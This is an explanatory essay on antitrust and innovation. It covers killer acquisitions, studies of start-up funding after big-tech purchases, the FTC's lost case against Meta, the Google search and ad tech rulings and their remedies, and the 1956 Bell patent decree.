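It seems doubtful that users of many consumer apps wait to adopt a new app because its maker might be bought. Installing a free app takes a minute, and most users probably do not think about who might buy it. Instagram and WhatsApp both grew very quickly before Facebook bought them. Waiting is more plausible for customers of business software, who may spend months moving their data, and for app designers, who follow the industry closely. Kamepalli and colleagues found that venture investment fell in start-ups similar to those that Facebook and Google had bought, but Koski and colleagues point out that this evidence covers only seven software companies bought between 2016 and 2018. A fall in investment also does not show that users or designers had waited.

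### Killer acquisitions in medicine

In the kill zone, start-ups never get funded. A killer acquisition happens later, when an incumbent buys a company to stop its project. Suppose finishing a new drug would cost 300. An independent company would earn 400 from it and would finish the work. An incumbent that already earns 900 from a similar drug would earn, say, 950 by selling both, because most patients who took the new drug would be switching from the old one. Once it owns the project, the incumbent has no reason to spend 300 to gain 50.

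*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) tests whether pharmaceutical companies buy potential rivals to shut down their drug projects. It follows projects through development and compares those bought by a company with an overlapping drug, one that treated the same condition in the same way, with those bought by other companies. Buyers were less likely to continue developing the overlapping projects. The difference was largest when the buyer faced little competition or had many years left on its patent, and so had most to lose from a new rival. The paper estimates that 5.3 to 7.4 per cent of the acquisitions in its sample were killer acquisitions. These deals were unusually common just below the size at which companies must notify the antitrust authorities.

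Buyers also drop drugs because they do not work, but that would not explain why they more often drop the ones that compete with their own. The evidence that some companies buy projects to end them is strong, but the estimate implies that more than nine in ten purchases had some other purpose, even in an industry that suits the strategy well.

Economists can see when a drug project stops because it has a name and moves through clinical trials that outsiders can follow. Software projects have no equivalent public record, and a closed app is weak evidence of a killer acquisition because the buyer may have moved the start-up's code and engineers into another product. Bauer and Prado argue in *Big-Tech Acquisitions and Venture Capital Funding for Start-ups* that the benefits of a purchase do not depend on whether the start-up survives as a brand or a separate unit.

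Ending one project also protects a drug company more than it protects a software company, because patents and years of trials make it hard for anyone else to develop a close substitute for a drug, while another team can often write a similar app within months. In the largest disputed software purchases, Facebook kept Instagram and WhatsApp running and expanded them. If those purchases did harm, it was because the two apps stopped being independent rivals, and that harm would not appear in data on discontinued products.

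Patents are another way to look for lost innovation across industries. The OECD's *Acquisitions and their effect on start-up innovation* (2025) used data on companies in 60 countries from 2001 to 2021. Start-ups that incumbents bought had been highly innovative and were technologically close to their buyers. After the purchase, they patented less, and their buyers' patenting did not rise to match. This is consistent with the theory that some incumbents suppress what they buy, but there are less worrying explanations. Buyers choose start-ups that have recently been very inventive, and such a run is unlikely to last under any owner. The engineers may do equally useful work that the buyer does not patent. And if a company with thousands of patents a year gains ten from a start-up's former staff, the increase is hard to detect.

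### Entry and funding after the first purchase

Koski and colleagues conducted the broadest study of the kill zone. They divided technology into 742 product markets, such as casual games or fantasy sports, and followed each one from 2002 to 2021 using Crunchbase, a database of start-ups. They asked what happened after Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft or IBM first bought a firm in a market. In one version, they paired these target markets with markets in the same industry group where none of the six had bought a firm and the number of firms had been growing at a similar rate. This left 123 target markets in the United States and 76 in the European Union.

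In both regions, new firms' rate of entry into the target markets fell by over 20 per cent relative to the comparison markets within five years. Venture funding fell by 56 per cent in Europe. Koski and colleagues' accepted manuscript misprints the American fall in funding as 678 per cent, which is impossible, but their yearly estimates imply a fall of between 65 and 86 per cent by the fourth year, depending on the sample. The European figure varies more between samples. In the full, unpaired sample, the estimates imply a fall of only about 13 per cent.

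These percentages are less exact than they look. Koski and colleagues used the logarithm of funding, and because zero has no logarithm, they treated markets with no funding as if they had received $1,000. A drop from $1 million to nothing in a small market therefore counts as much as a drop from $1 billion to $1 million in a large one. The results are better evidence that funding fell than of how much money start-ups lost.

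The American target markets were also unusual before the first purchase, with more entry and much more funding than the comparison markets. Much of the measured fall is the loss of this lead. In the full sample, American funding was about level with funding in the comparison markets by the third year. We would see the same pattern if large companies tended to buy into a field near the top of a boom that was going to end anyway. The timing gives some support to this explanation, because in every version of the analysis the funding lead was already smaller two years before the purchase than three years before.

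Koski and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain their results, partly because the results cover hundreds of purchases in many technologies over two decades. But companies could still buy near the peak in each of those technologies. Other results are harder to attribute to a boom. Funding in the European target markets had not been unusually high, yet from the sixth year onwards it was significantly lower than funding in the comparison markets. In the American markets with at least ten years of data, funding also fell well below the comparison level, while the end of a boom would normally only bring it back to that level.

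Investors may fund several similar start-ups in the hope that Google will buy one. Once Google bought one, the others would lose their most likely buyer, and investors would stop funding them. Koski and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this explanation from a kill zone, in which investors hold back for fear of the incumbent. The distinction matters for policy because a ban on purchases would encourage investment if the kill zone is the cause, but discourage it if investors had been hoping for a sale.

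In *Start-up Acquisitions, Venture Capital and Innovation*, Gugler, Szücs and Wohak (2023) also found that investment fell. Comparison with control groups showed that several hundred purchases by Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft had a clearly negative effect on venture funding. The effect on patents depended on the buyer and the period, and about one purchase in ten reduced both funding and patenting. The effects on funding and patents both improved as the five companies' products became more alike and they competed more with one another. We would expect this from the bargaining formula, since a start-up with a second serious bidder need not accept half of what the first one would gain.

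### The study that found a rise

Bauer and Prado reached the opposite conclusion about funding. They analysed 32,367 venture deals between 2010 and 2020 and 392 purchases by the same five companies. Worldwide, the number of venture deals in an industry segment was 20.1 per cent higher in the four quarters after a purchase. In the United States deals rose by 21.1 per cent and funding by 30.7 per cent. In Europe funding rose by 130.6 per cent, though the number of deals did not change significantly. Bauer and Prado suggest that investors take a purchase as a sign that a field has a future.

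They then compared each segment with others that had a similar history of purchases. The worldwide increase remained, but it was largest in the first quarter and soon faded. Within the United States, only the first purchase in a segment had a significant effect. This second method is the better test, because large companies buy into fields that are already attracting money, and funding might have kept rising without the purchases. Neither method showed a systematic fall in funding.

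Both sets of results can be right. Bauer and Prado looked mainly at the year after a purchase, while Koski and colleagues found the clearest falls after five years or more. Investors may rush in after a purchase because they expect another, then retreat when it does not come. The breadth of the markets studied may also matter. After a platform buys a photo-sharing app, investors could put more money into mobile apps in general but less into photo sharing. Researchers would then see investment rise if they studied broad segments and fall if they studied narrow product markets.

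Other findings reviewed by Koski and colleagues are also mixed. Developers of rival apps updated their products less after a large technology company bought a competitor. But the buyers often patented more, and purchases by the five largest companies were not systematically more harmful than those by other leading buyers. None of these studies measured how the start-ups would have fared had they stayed independent, or what users gained or lost.

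The evidence that funding falls in the long run in markets close to an acquired company's seems stronger than the evidence against it, but the cause is uncertain. This evidence does not support a ban on all purchases by large technology companies. If around one purchase in ten is harmful by Gugler and colleagues' measure, a ban would also stop the other nine, including some that founders had in mind as their reason for starting a company.

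The harm can be large even if the share is small. Suppose ten purchases each improve a product by an amount worth $500 million to users, but one of the ten start-ups would have grown into a rival worth $20 billion to them. Allowing all ten leaves users $15 billion worse off. If nobody can tell in advance which start-up it will be, each purchase looks 90 per cent likely to be harmless, and an authority that must show harm is probable will lose every case. It may do no better by waiting until it knows which start-up mattered, as the FTC found when it sued Facebook's parent company, Meta.

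### Instagram, WhatsApp and the FTC's case

Kevin Systrom and Mike Krieger launched Instagram in 2010 and sold it to Facebook in 2012 for an announced $1 billion. In 2014 Facebook bought the messaging service WhatsApp for an announced $19 billion. Either price could have included the app's value on its own, the value Facebook could add to it, and the benefit to Facebook of removing a possible rival. The FTC examined both purchases at the time and allowed them.

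In December 2020 the FTC sued Facebook, alleging that it had illegally kept a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning services for sharing with friends and family, by buying the competitors it considered most threatening. The agency argued that Facebook feared WhatsApp would build a social network of its own. It did not accuse Facebook of closing the apps it bought. The FTC defined the market to include only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small network called MeWe.

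Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025, after a trial of more than six weeks. The statute that the FTC relied on lets it seek an injunction when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Boasberg read this to mean that the FTC had to prove Meta has a monopoly now, and that proof of one in 2012 or 2014 would not be enough.

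Boasberg then found that Meta's apps had changed so much that they competed with TikTok and YouTube. Americans spent only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook, and 7 per cent of their time on Instagram, looking at content from friends. They spent most of the rest watching short videos from strangers, much like those on TikTok. With TikTok and YouTube included, Meta had about 30 per cent of the time users spent in the market, far below what courts accept as a monopoly. He thought including YouTube was more debatable, but without it Meta's share was still only 54 per cent, down from an estimated 58 per cent in 2022.

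The FTC also cited Meta's high profits as direct evidence of monopoly. Boasberg replied that good management, better advertising technology or risky investments that paid off could explain them equally well, and that the agency's experts had not tested these possibilities. He added that Meta's expected returns had risen as it moved away from friends' posts, where it supposedly had a monopoly, and towards video, where it had strong competitors. This last argument is persuasive, because profits that came mainly from a monopoly over sharing with friends should have shrunk as that activity became less important.

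On quality, the agency argued that more ads amounted to a higher price. Boasberg found that the apps had improved overall and that users hardly minded the ads. When Meta offered Europeans an ad-free version for a monthly fee, fewer than one user in 10,000 accepted.

Boasberg did not decide whether buying Instagram and WhatsApp had harmed competition, because the FTC had failed to prove a current monopoly. So he did not find that the purchases were good for users, or establish what an independent Instagram would have become.

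### The economists' objection and the appeal

*Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal* (2026) asks the appeals court to reverse the judgment, arguing that Boasberg made a well-known mistake called the Cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 Supreme Court case about the packaging material. To define a market, economists often ask whether a single seller of a set of products could profitably raise the price a little. If customers would switch to other products, those products belong in the market too. The test gives the wrong answer when the price is already at the monopoly level.

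The monopolist in the first section shows why. It charges 30 customers 70 each for a service that costs 40 to provide, and earns a profit of 900. If it raised the price by 10 per cent, to 77, it would lose seven customers and its profit would fall to 851. An economist who started from 70 would therefore conclude that competition was holding the price down, while one who started from the competitive price of 40 would see that a single seller could profitably charge more. Customers have alternatives worth switching to at a price of 70 only because the monopolist has already raised the price to the most profitable level.

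The professors say that Boasberg should have looked for the market in which the purchases reduced competition, even if Meta also competes with TikTok in another. Otherwise, they warn, a platform can monopolise one market, expand into a neighbouring one and then argue that it has no monopoly in the two combined. They also cite evidence that users spent only 7 per cent more time on Facebook when it showed them no advertisements. They think this is compatible with monopoly power, because removing advertisements would lose Meta a lot of revenue and increase use only slightly. The figure is also compatible with Boasberg's explanation that users do not mind the advertisements much.

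The professors' general point about the test is correct, but it does not prove that Meta had a monopoly. To know whether the starting price was a monopoly price, a court needs independent evidence of the competitive price, which is especially hard to find when users have never paid money. The warning about delay is harder to answer. A company that buys its most dangerous rival and keeps its monopoly for eight years has collected eight years of extra profit by the time TikTok arrives. Under Boasberg's reading, the FTC could not then use this kind of lawsuit against the purchase. The founders who sold would keep their money whatever the court decided, so any deterrent has to work by making buyers offer less.

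The FTC appealed in January 2026. In May it argued that the court should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the FTC sued, not when the case came to trial (Law360, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). More than two dozen state attorneys general supported the appeal. Meta replied in August that the FTC's reading of the law was unprecedented and conflicted with recent Supreme Court decisions (MLex, *Meta urges US appeals court to affirm win in FTC's monopolization case*, 2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Meta later that month, when the court had not yet scheduled oral argument. In early October the FTC again asked the judges to revive the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

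The FTC might still lose even if the court assessed Meta's market power as of December 2020, when the agency sued. TikTok had already been in the United States for two years by then, so Meta could argue that the market was wider than Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and MeWe. If the agency did prove a monopoly at that date, it would also have to show that Meta had kept it by buying Instagram and WhatsApp.

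## How dominant platforms keep rivals out: the Google cases

The government failed to show that Meta has a monopoly, but it has won two monopolization cases against Google. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general web search and in the text advertisements that appear with search results. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolized two of the tools websites use to sell advertising space. Neither judge broke the company up. The search case shows most clearly how a company can win a market with a better product and then spend its profits to keep rivals out.

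### Paying to be the default search engine

A default search engine is the one a browser or phone uses unless the user changes the setting. Google pays Apple, Samsung, the browser developer Mozilla and mobile carriers a share of its advertising revenue to be the default on their products. According to Mehta's 2024 ruling, Google paid $26.3 billion under such contracts in 2021, almost four times its other search-specific costs combined. Apple alone received about $20 billion in 2022. About half of all American searches came through browsers and devices that the contracts covered.

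The payments are part of a loop. Being the default search engine brings Google more searches. Google learns from each search which results people click, and this helps it rank results, especially for unusual queries that a smaller search engine rarely receives. Better results keep users, and a large audience attracts advertisers, who bid against one another and raise the price of each advertisement. Google can then afford a larger payment when the contract comes up for renewal.

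Suppose people make 10 billion searches a year in one browser, and 80 per cent of the searches go to whichever engine is the default. Google earns 4 cents in advertising from each search, while its only rival, which has poorer data, earns 2 cents. Either company would gain 6 billion searches a year from being the default, so the position is worth $240 million to Google and $120 million to the rival. Google can outbid the rival by paying just over $120 million. The rival then goes without those searches for another year, so it gathers little new data and cannot offer more next time.

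Google may be willing to pay even more than $240 million, because if the rival got the default, it would improve and start to win Google's users in other browsers too. As in Gilbert and Newbery's example, an incumbent will pay extra to avoid facing a stronger competitor.

Mehta found that this had happened to Google's actual rivals. Google received nine times as many searches a day as all of them combined, and nineteen times as many on mobile devices. In his later opinion on remedies for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, he wrote that the contracts had stopped rivals from building the searches and data they needed to compete, and had discouraged others from investing in search or entering the market. Google had held over 80 per cent of the market since at least 2009, according to *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, a summary of the 2024 ruling by the law firm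 Jenner & Block. Mehta also found that Google set the price of text advertisements without worrying about how rivals might respond.

Apple was a potential rival, with the money and users to launch a search engine, but Mehta found that Google's payments gave it a reason not to. In this respect the payments resemble the buyouts in the last section, except that Google pays Apple every year instead of buying it.

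### Google's defence of its search contracts

Google argued that it won the defaults because it had the best search engine, and that anyone who preferred another could switch in a few clicks. Mehta accepted much of this. He wrote that Google had hired skilled engineers, kept innovating and produced the best search engine in the industry. Eddy Cue, a senior Apple executive, testified that no price would have persuaded Apple to switch to Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Google could also point out that most people who own Windows computers search with Google, even though the computers come with Microsoft's browser and Bing as the default.

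Mehta answered that Apple had no real alternative, partly because the contracts had kept Bing and others from improving. He also had Google's own estimate from 2020 that, if it lost the default on iPhones and other Apple mobile devices, it would lose 60 to 80 per cent of its searches there and $28.2 to $32.7 billion in net revenue. Google evidently did not expect nearly all users to come looking for it.

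The estimate is strong evidence that defaults matter, but it does not show that users would have been better off without the contracts. If Apple had switched to Bing in 2015, iPhone owners who never change their settings might have had worse search results for several years, in return for a chance of stronger competition later. Google's early lead owed much to the quality of its search, and the contracts made it harder to tell how long quality alone would have preserved that lead.

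### The publisher ad server, the exchange and the tie

The second case concerns advertisements on websites that Google does not own, such as newspapers and recipe sites. When a reader opens a page, software called a publisher ad server chooses an advertisement for each space. It can offer the space on an ad exchange, which auctions it while the page loads. Advertisers bid through buying tools. Google owns a leading product at each stage: the ad server DFP, the exchange AdX and the buying tool AdWords, now called Google Ads. An internal Google document compared this to Goldman Sachs or Citibank owning the New York Stock Exchange.

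The advertising trade publication PPC Land (2026) puts DFP's share of the publisher ad server market at 91 per cent. Many websites depended on AdX to reach the advertisers who used AdWords. Google let them receive real-time bids from AdX only if they used DFP. Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally tied the two products by making publishers who needed AdX take DFP as well.

Suppose a website earns $100 through DFP, including $30 from AdX bids that it would lose if it switched servers. A rival's better server would raise the site's other revenue by 20 per cent, from $70 to $84. That is still less than $100, so the site stays with DFP. The rival would have to raise the other revenue by 43 per cent to match DFP. Without the tie, the site would keep the $30 from AdX and earn at least $114 with the rival's server. The tie therefore lets Google keep the website even if Google's server is worse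 than the rival's.

Google also wrote auction rules that favoured AdX. Under "first look", AdX could buy a space before other exchanges were allowed to bid. If a website's minimum price was $3 and an AdX bidder met it, the space was sold before a bidder on another exchange could offer $5. Under "last look", AdX could see the best outside bid and then beat it. If that bid was $5, an AdX advertiser who might have offered $6 in a sealed auction could win by paying a cent more than $5, ignoring fees. In both cases, rival exchanges lost sales and the website earned less.

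When Google gave up last look in 2019, it introduced "unified pricing rules", which stopped websites from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges. Websites that wanted to depend less on Google had used higher minimums for AdX to send more of their business to other exchanges.

Google's ad exchange, AdX, kept about 20 per cent of what advertisers paid, and Judge Brinkema found that this fee was higher than it would have been under competition. If the competitive fee were 10 per cent, for example, half of what AdX collected would be monopoly rent. According to the Department of Justice, which won the case, she concluded that Google had harmed its publishing customers, the competitive process and, ultimately, readers of the open web.

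Google argued, relying on the Supreme Court's *Trinko* decision, that a company has no duty to deal with its competitors. Jenner & Block's *U.S. et al. v. Google LLC* explains that Brinkema rejected this defence because the tie restricted publishers, who were Google's customers, and went beyond a refusal to help rivals. Google also argued that integrating its tools gave customers a better service. That argument has some force, since one company can make its products work together quickly and screen out fraudulent advertisements. But Google could have made DFP work well with AdX without denying AdX's bids to everyone else.

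However, Brinkema dismissed the government's claim about a third market, for networks that serve advertisers, because the government had not defined that market properly. She also did not find that Google had harmed competition by buying DoubleClick, the company that created DFP, or Admeld, another advertising technology company.

The ad tech case is a weaker example of a market won by quality than the search case. Judge Brinkema found that Google had illegally acquired its two monopolies as well as maintained them. Its advantage came largely from advertisers who already used AdWords, many of them to appear in Google's search results. Google used the demand it had earned from them in one market to control others.

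### Mehta's remedies in the search case

The Justice Department and the states asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and to leave open a sale of the Android operating system later if necessary. They also wanted to ban payments for defaults and keep the judgment in force for up to ten years. Google said a three-year ban on exclusive contracts was enough, and that it had already removed the harmful terms.

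In September 2025 Mehta declined to order the sale of Chrome or Android. He wrote that the plaintiffs "overreached", because Google had not used either one to impose the illegal restraints. Selling Chrome might still have helped competition. About a fifth of American searches came through copies of Chrome that users had downloaded themselves, with Google as the default, and a new owner could have offered that default to the highest bidder.

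Mehta was also not convinced that Google owed enough of its dominance to the illegal contracts to justify breaking it up. The founders' fortunes are hard to divide into innovation profit and rent for the same reason, since Google had both the best search engine and the exclusive contracts for more than a decade.

Google may therefore still pay for defaults, but the contracts can no longer be exclusive. It cannot stop a partner from also distributing another search engine, browser or AI product, and it cannot make a payment conditional on the partner keeping a Google product in place for more than a year. Mehta allowed the payments because stopping them would have caused serious and in some cases "crippling" harm to the companies that receive them. A ban might also have left Google better off. If Apple had kept Google as its default because it was the best search engine, Google would have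 saved some $20 billion a year and lost few searches.

The weakness of this remedy is that Google can still outbid everyone. In the earlier example, the rival's best offer depends on what it earns per search.

| Rival's revenue per search | Rival's best offer | Google's gain after outbidding it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | $120 million | $120 million |
| 3 cents | $180 million | $60 million |
| 4 cents | $240 million | None |

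Annual contracts and the end of exclusivity give a rival more chances to bid, but it will keep losing the default until it earns about as much from a search as Google does. The other parts of the order therefore matter more. Google must give qualified competitors some of the data in its search index and some of its data on how users interact with results. It must also sell them search results and text advertisements to show while they develop their own. Mehta thought this would deny Google part of what it had gained illegally.

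He limited the help, however. Google does not have to share its advertising data, and it can sell the results and advertisements largely on ordinary commercial terms. A rival might therefore improve its results and still earn less than Google from each search. If it bought its advertisements from Google, part of its revenue would go to Google.

Mehta extended the ban on exclusive contracts to Google's AI products, the Gemini app and Google Assistant. No witness at the first trial had described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. Google argued that AI was already highly competitive and that restrictions would unfairly hold it back. Mehta wanted to prevent Google from using its dominance in search to control the AI market, although he expected AI to bring more competition than any search engine had.

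Mehta turned down several other proposals. He did not make Google show users a screen for choosing a search engine, partly because the evidence had not shown that such screens increase competition. Google must publish important changes to its advertising auctions, so that it cannot raise prices by adjusting them in secret. The judgment lasts six years, and a technical committee will help enforce it. Mehta wrote that predicting the future of an industry was "not exactly a judge's forte", and he seems to have preferred a remedy that might do too little to one that might do lasting damage.

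### The government's case for breaking up Google's advertising business

In the second case, the government asked the court to make Google sell AdX within a year. It also asked that Google publish the code DFP uses to make its final choice of advertisement, and sell the rest of DFP later if competition had not returned. The Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Post-Trial Brief* (2025) argues that orders about conduct would require Google to act against its own interests for years, while a court checked software that outsiders can barely inspect.

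Suppose advertisers spend $10 billion a year through Google's buying tool, and a small change to its software moves 5 per cent of this from other exchanges to AdX. At a fee of 20 per cent, Google earns another $100 million. To stop this, a monitor must notice the change and prove that Google made it to favour AdX, even though Google's engineers may have several good reasons for making it. If somebody else owned AdX, Google would not earn that fee, so it would have less reason to make the change.

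The government also argued that competitors and customers needed reassurance. A website will not pay to switch ad servers, and investors will not fund a new one, if they expect Google to find another way to favour its own. An order can therefore fail even if Google obeys it, because rivals have to believe in advance that Google will comply. Start-ups in the kill zone face a similar problem, since they suffer from what users expect to happen later.

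In its post-trial brief, Google said that all of the government's fact witnesses had agreed that Google's proposed rules would restore competition if the company followed them. The government said that nearly every industry witness thought conduct rules would be inadequate. The two accounts are compatible, because the witnesses thought the rules were good but did not trust Google to follow them. Google's stronger argument was that the government's lead economist had told Judge Brinkema she would not need to order a sale if the rules were well written and enforced.

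### Brinkema's reasons for refusing

On 2 September 2026 Brinkema rejected the sale of AdX, the publication of DFP's code and the possible later sale of the rest of DFP. Her full opinion became public two weeks later. She wrote that a sale was "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*.

Brinkema's judgment that a sale was unrealistic rested partly on the lack of a buyer. Companies that might have bought AdX testified, but would not commit before examining the business. Montoya, who supported a break-up, finds this objection surprising because buyers always want to examine a business first. Montoya is right that any government would find it hard to produce a committed buyer before it had an order. Still, Brinkema had reason to worry about who could afford AdX. Digiday reports that during the trial she mentioned Microsoft as an obvious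 candidate, but said that purchase would need its own antitrust review.

Delay was another concern. Google would have appealed, and the courts would almost certainly have suspended the sale until they decided the appeal. Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google's ad tech empire* (2025) estimated that appeals could take 18 to 30 months, which would have postponed any sale until well into 2028. Conduct rules can take effect within about a year, but the government had also requested these for the period before a sale, so Brinkema could order both.

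Brinkema also thought that AI might transform the industry before Google had finished separating the businesses, though she accepted that it had affected advertising technology less than search. The government replied that AI had not produced a substitute for an exchange or an ad server, and had mainly taken readers away from websites by answering their questions directly. If that continues, Google's tools will have less advertising to sell, but Google could still control what is left. Her argument is a better reason to doubt that a sale would be worthwhile than to expect competition.

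Google argued that no court had ever ordered a sale to remedy a tie, and Brinkema agreed. The government relied on older cases in which the Supreme Court had approved the sale of monopolies that companies had acquired illegally. Its argument for a sale should have been stronger here than in the search case, because Brinkema had already found that illegal conduct helped create Google's monopolies in advertising technology, whereas Mehta doubted that the illegal contracts explained enough of Google's dominance in search. She nevertheless held that break-ups were not meant to provide certainty about Google's future conduct.

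Reason's *Judge rejects Trump administration's plan to break up Google's ad business* (2026) describes a break-up as punishment for building the best product. That description fits the search case better than the ad case. Websites may well have liked DFP, but Brinkema found that Google had required them to use it to reach advertisers they needed.

### What Google must now do

Brinkema accepted most of the conduct rules the two sides had proposed. According to the Department of Justice (2026), AdX must send real-time bids to rival ad servers, which removes the tie. AdX and DFP must work with Prebid, open-source software that lets many exchanges bid at once. AdWords may not favour Google's own exchange in its bidding, and Google must explain how its auctions work. The rules also forbid first look and last look. A monitor will oversee compliance for six years.

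In the earlier example, a rival server that improves a website's other revenue by 20 per cent should now win the business. Before the details of the order were public, Jay Friedman, an advertising executive who testified for the government, asked how a website could leave DFP and still reach Google's advertisers. Under the order, a website can do so if bids reach the rival server as quickly and with as much information as they reach DFP.

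Montoya lists several gaps. Brinkema rejected almost all the proposed protections against retaliation and left out DV360, the tool that large advertisers use. She also refused to make Google set aside half its revenue from AdX and DFP, some of which would have helped websites pay to switch. Scott Messer, a consultant quoted by Digiday, sees a larger risk in Google's continued control of advertisers' demand, because the company could decide that sending their money to outside websites is no longer worthwhile. A new Google feature already lets large advertisers buy space directly and bypass AdX.

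Google made some of the changes before the order. It dropped its unified pricing rules in December 2025, and it kept offering to accept more restrictions during and after the remedies trial. The threat of a sale probably led to some of these concessions. Future defendants will have less to fear if they conclude that judges will never order one.

### Did the government prepare its remedies badly?

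Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* points out that the Justice Department and the FTC have lost all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies. The FTC's case against Meta failed before the court had to consider a remedy. In the two Google cases, the government's proposed remedies were partly to blame.

In the first week of the advertising remedies trial, Brinkema dismissed much of the testimony as a repeat of the earlier trial and asked for people who could tell her whether a sale was feasible, according to AdExchanger's *DOJ v. Google*. By the closing arguments, the government still could not name a buyer.

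The government's plan was also complicated. In AdExchanger's *How Google Stands in the DOJ's Ad Tech Antitrust Suit*, Arielle Garcia of Check My Ads, an advertising industry watchdog, who followed the trial closely, said the government had made its case harder by proposing to separate DFP's "final auction logic" from the rest of the product and to decide years later whether to sell what remained. She would have asked for an immediate sale of both AdX and DFP, because judges know that companies sell whole businesses all the time.

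Her criticism is plausible, though a larger request might have alarmed Brinkema even more, since Mehta thought the government had asked for too much in the search case. The search proposal was weak because the government wanted to take away a browser that Google had not used to break the law. In advertising, the government chose the right business but could not show in enough detail how another company would run it.

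The government had some evidence that its plan was workable. PPC Land (2026) reports that Google had studied closing AdX and publishing DFP's auction code. But studying a change does not show that it would be cheap or safe, and the government's technical expert conceded that Google's engineers understood the products better than he did. A monopolist usually has that advantage in a dispute over its own break-up. Enforcers could reduce the advantage by hiring engineers and approaching buyers before the first trial ends, but they would risk wasting that work if they lost.

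### Appeals and private lawsuits

Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set the exact terms of the judgment in the search case in December 2025, and both sides have appealed. In January 2026 Google challenged the finding that it had broken the law and asked to postpone the data sharing. The Justice Department and a group of states appealed in February over the remedies Mehta had refused.

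In the advertising case, Brinkema gave the parties until 2 October 2026 to propose the wording of a final judgment. Google has said since April 2025 that it will appeal the liability ruling. The Justice Department called the remedies a victory but has not ruled out appealing for the break-up it sought, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

Private lawsuits may cost Google more than the rules do. Plaintiffs who win can collect triple damages, and in October 2025 a federal court in New York decided that companies suing there do not have to prove Google's illegal conduct again, only that it harmed them and by how much. Rival exchanges and publishers, including PubMatic, Vox Media and The Atlantic, have sued. Teads, another plaintiff, says that rival exchanges would have won 6.88 trillion more advertising spaces between 2017 and 2023 if Google had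 bid through them as its competitors do. Europe has also fined Google €2.95 billion for similar conduct.

These sums should deter other companies more than the remedies do, but they have a limited effect on the founders' wealth. Google's advertising technology business brought in $30 billion last year, about 8 per cent of Alphabet's revenue. Search contributes far more to Alphabet's value, and in the search case the court largely left in place Google's most profitable arrangement, paying to be the default search engine.

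### The cases against Amazon and Apple

The FTC and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023. They allege that it punishes sellers who offer lower prices on other websites, for example by making their products harder to find. If so, a rival shop that charged sellers lower fees could not attract customers with lower prices, because sellers would not dare to offer them. The plaintiffs also allege that sellers effectively have to use Amazon's warehouses and delivery service for their products to qualify for Prime, its subscription with free delivery. Amazon says it is promoting good prices and reliable delivery. Judge John Chun set the trial for February 2027.

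The Justice Department and a group of states sued Apple in March 2024. They allege that Apple protects the iPhone by restricting products that would make it easier to switch to a different phone, including cloud gaming services, digital wallets, and messaging apps and smartwatches that work equally well with other brands. Apple replies that its restrictions protect users' privacy and security and help make the iPhone attractive. Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss the case in June 2025 but had not yet set a trial date.

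## What antitrust enforcement does to innovation

Antitrust enforcement can help innovation by opening a market to rivals or by discouraging other companies from closing markets. Both effects weaken the longer a case takes. The Justice Department sued Google over search in October 2020, and both sides were still appealing more than five years later.

### When excluding rivals pays

A company that cares only about money will exclude its rivals if

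gain from exclusion > chance of losing in court × penalty/(1 + r)^T,

where T is the number of years before it pays the penalty and r is the return that investors demand.

In the first section, exclusive contracts with distributors raised a company's yearly profit by 225. If a court ends the contracts after eight years and r is 10 per cent, the extra profit is worth 1,200 on the day the company signs them. A fine paid eight years later is equivalent to only 47 per cent of its amount on that day. To cancel the gain, the fine would have to be about 2,570, or more than eleven years of the extra profit, even if the company were certain to lose. If the company has only a one-in-three chance of losing, it will probably keep the contracts for good, so its expected gain rises to 1,900. The fine would then have to be more than 13 times its total yearly profit of 900.

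| Years until the court rules | Value of the extra profit by then | Fine needed if the company is sure to lose | Fine needed if it has a one-in-three chance of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 390 | 470 | 5,900 |
| 8 | 1,200 | 2,570 | 12,200 |

When the US government wins a monopolization case, the court normally orders the company to change its conduct or structure but does not fine it. Without a fine, the challenged contracts are profitable even for a company that knows it will lose the case.

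Private lawsuits come closer to deterring it. The contracts raised the price from 55 to 70 for 30 customers, an overcharge of 450 a year. Triple damages for eight years would be 10,800, or about 5,040 when discounted to the date the company signs. If the company has a one-in-three chance of losing, the expected cost is 1,680, a little less than the gain of 1,900. A two-in-five chance would be enough to deter the company. But this assumes that every customer sues and recovers the full amount. Users of a free service pay no overcharge, so they would have none to triple. The excluded rivals may also have closed by the time the court rules. The price would then stay at 70, and the company would keep earning its extra profit after the order.

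### The 1956 decree that opened Bell's patents

Some of the best evidence on how antitrust remedies affect innovation comes from the Bell System, the telephone group owned by AT&T. In the 1950s its operating companies controlled 98 per cent of American long-distance facilities and 85 per cent of local ones, and they bought all their equipment from AT&T's manufacturer, Western Electric. The Bell System's research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor and the solar cell.

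The Justice Department sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against a split, and the government settled in 1956. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who asked. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) measured how much other companies built on the patents. A new patent must cite the earlier ones it builds on, even if they are free to use, so citations give a rough count of follow-on inventions. To estimate how many citations Bell's patents would have received without the decree, they compared each one with other patents from the same year and technology class that had received the same number of citations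 before the lawsuit. They used only patents that Bell had obtained before 1949, so that the lawsuit could not have influenced what Bell patented, and found matches for 4,533 of them among 70,180 patents owned by others.

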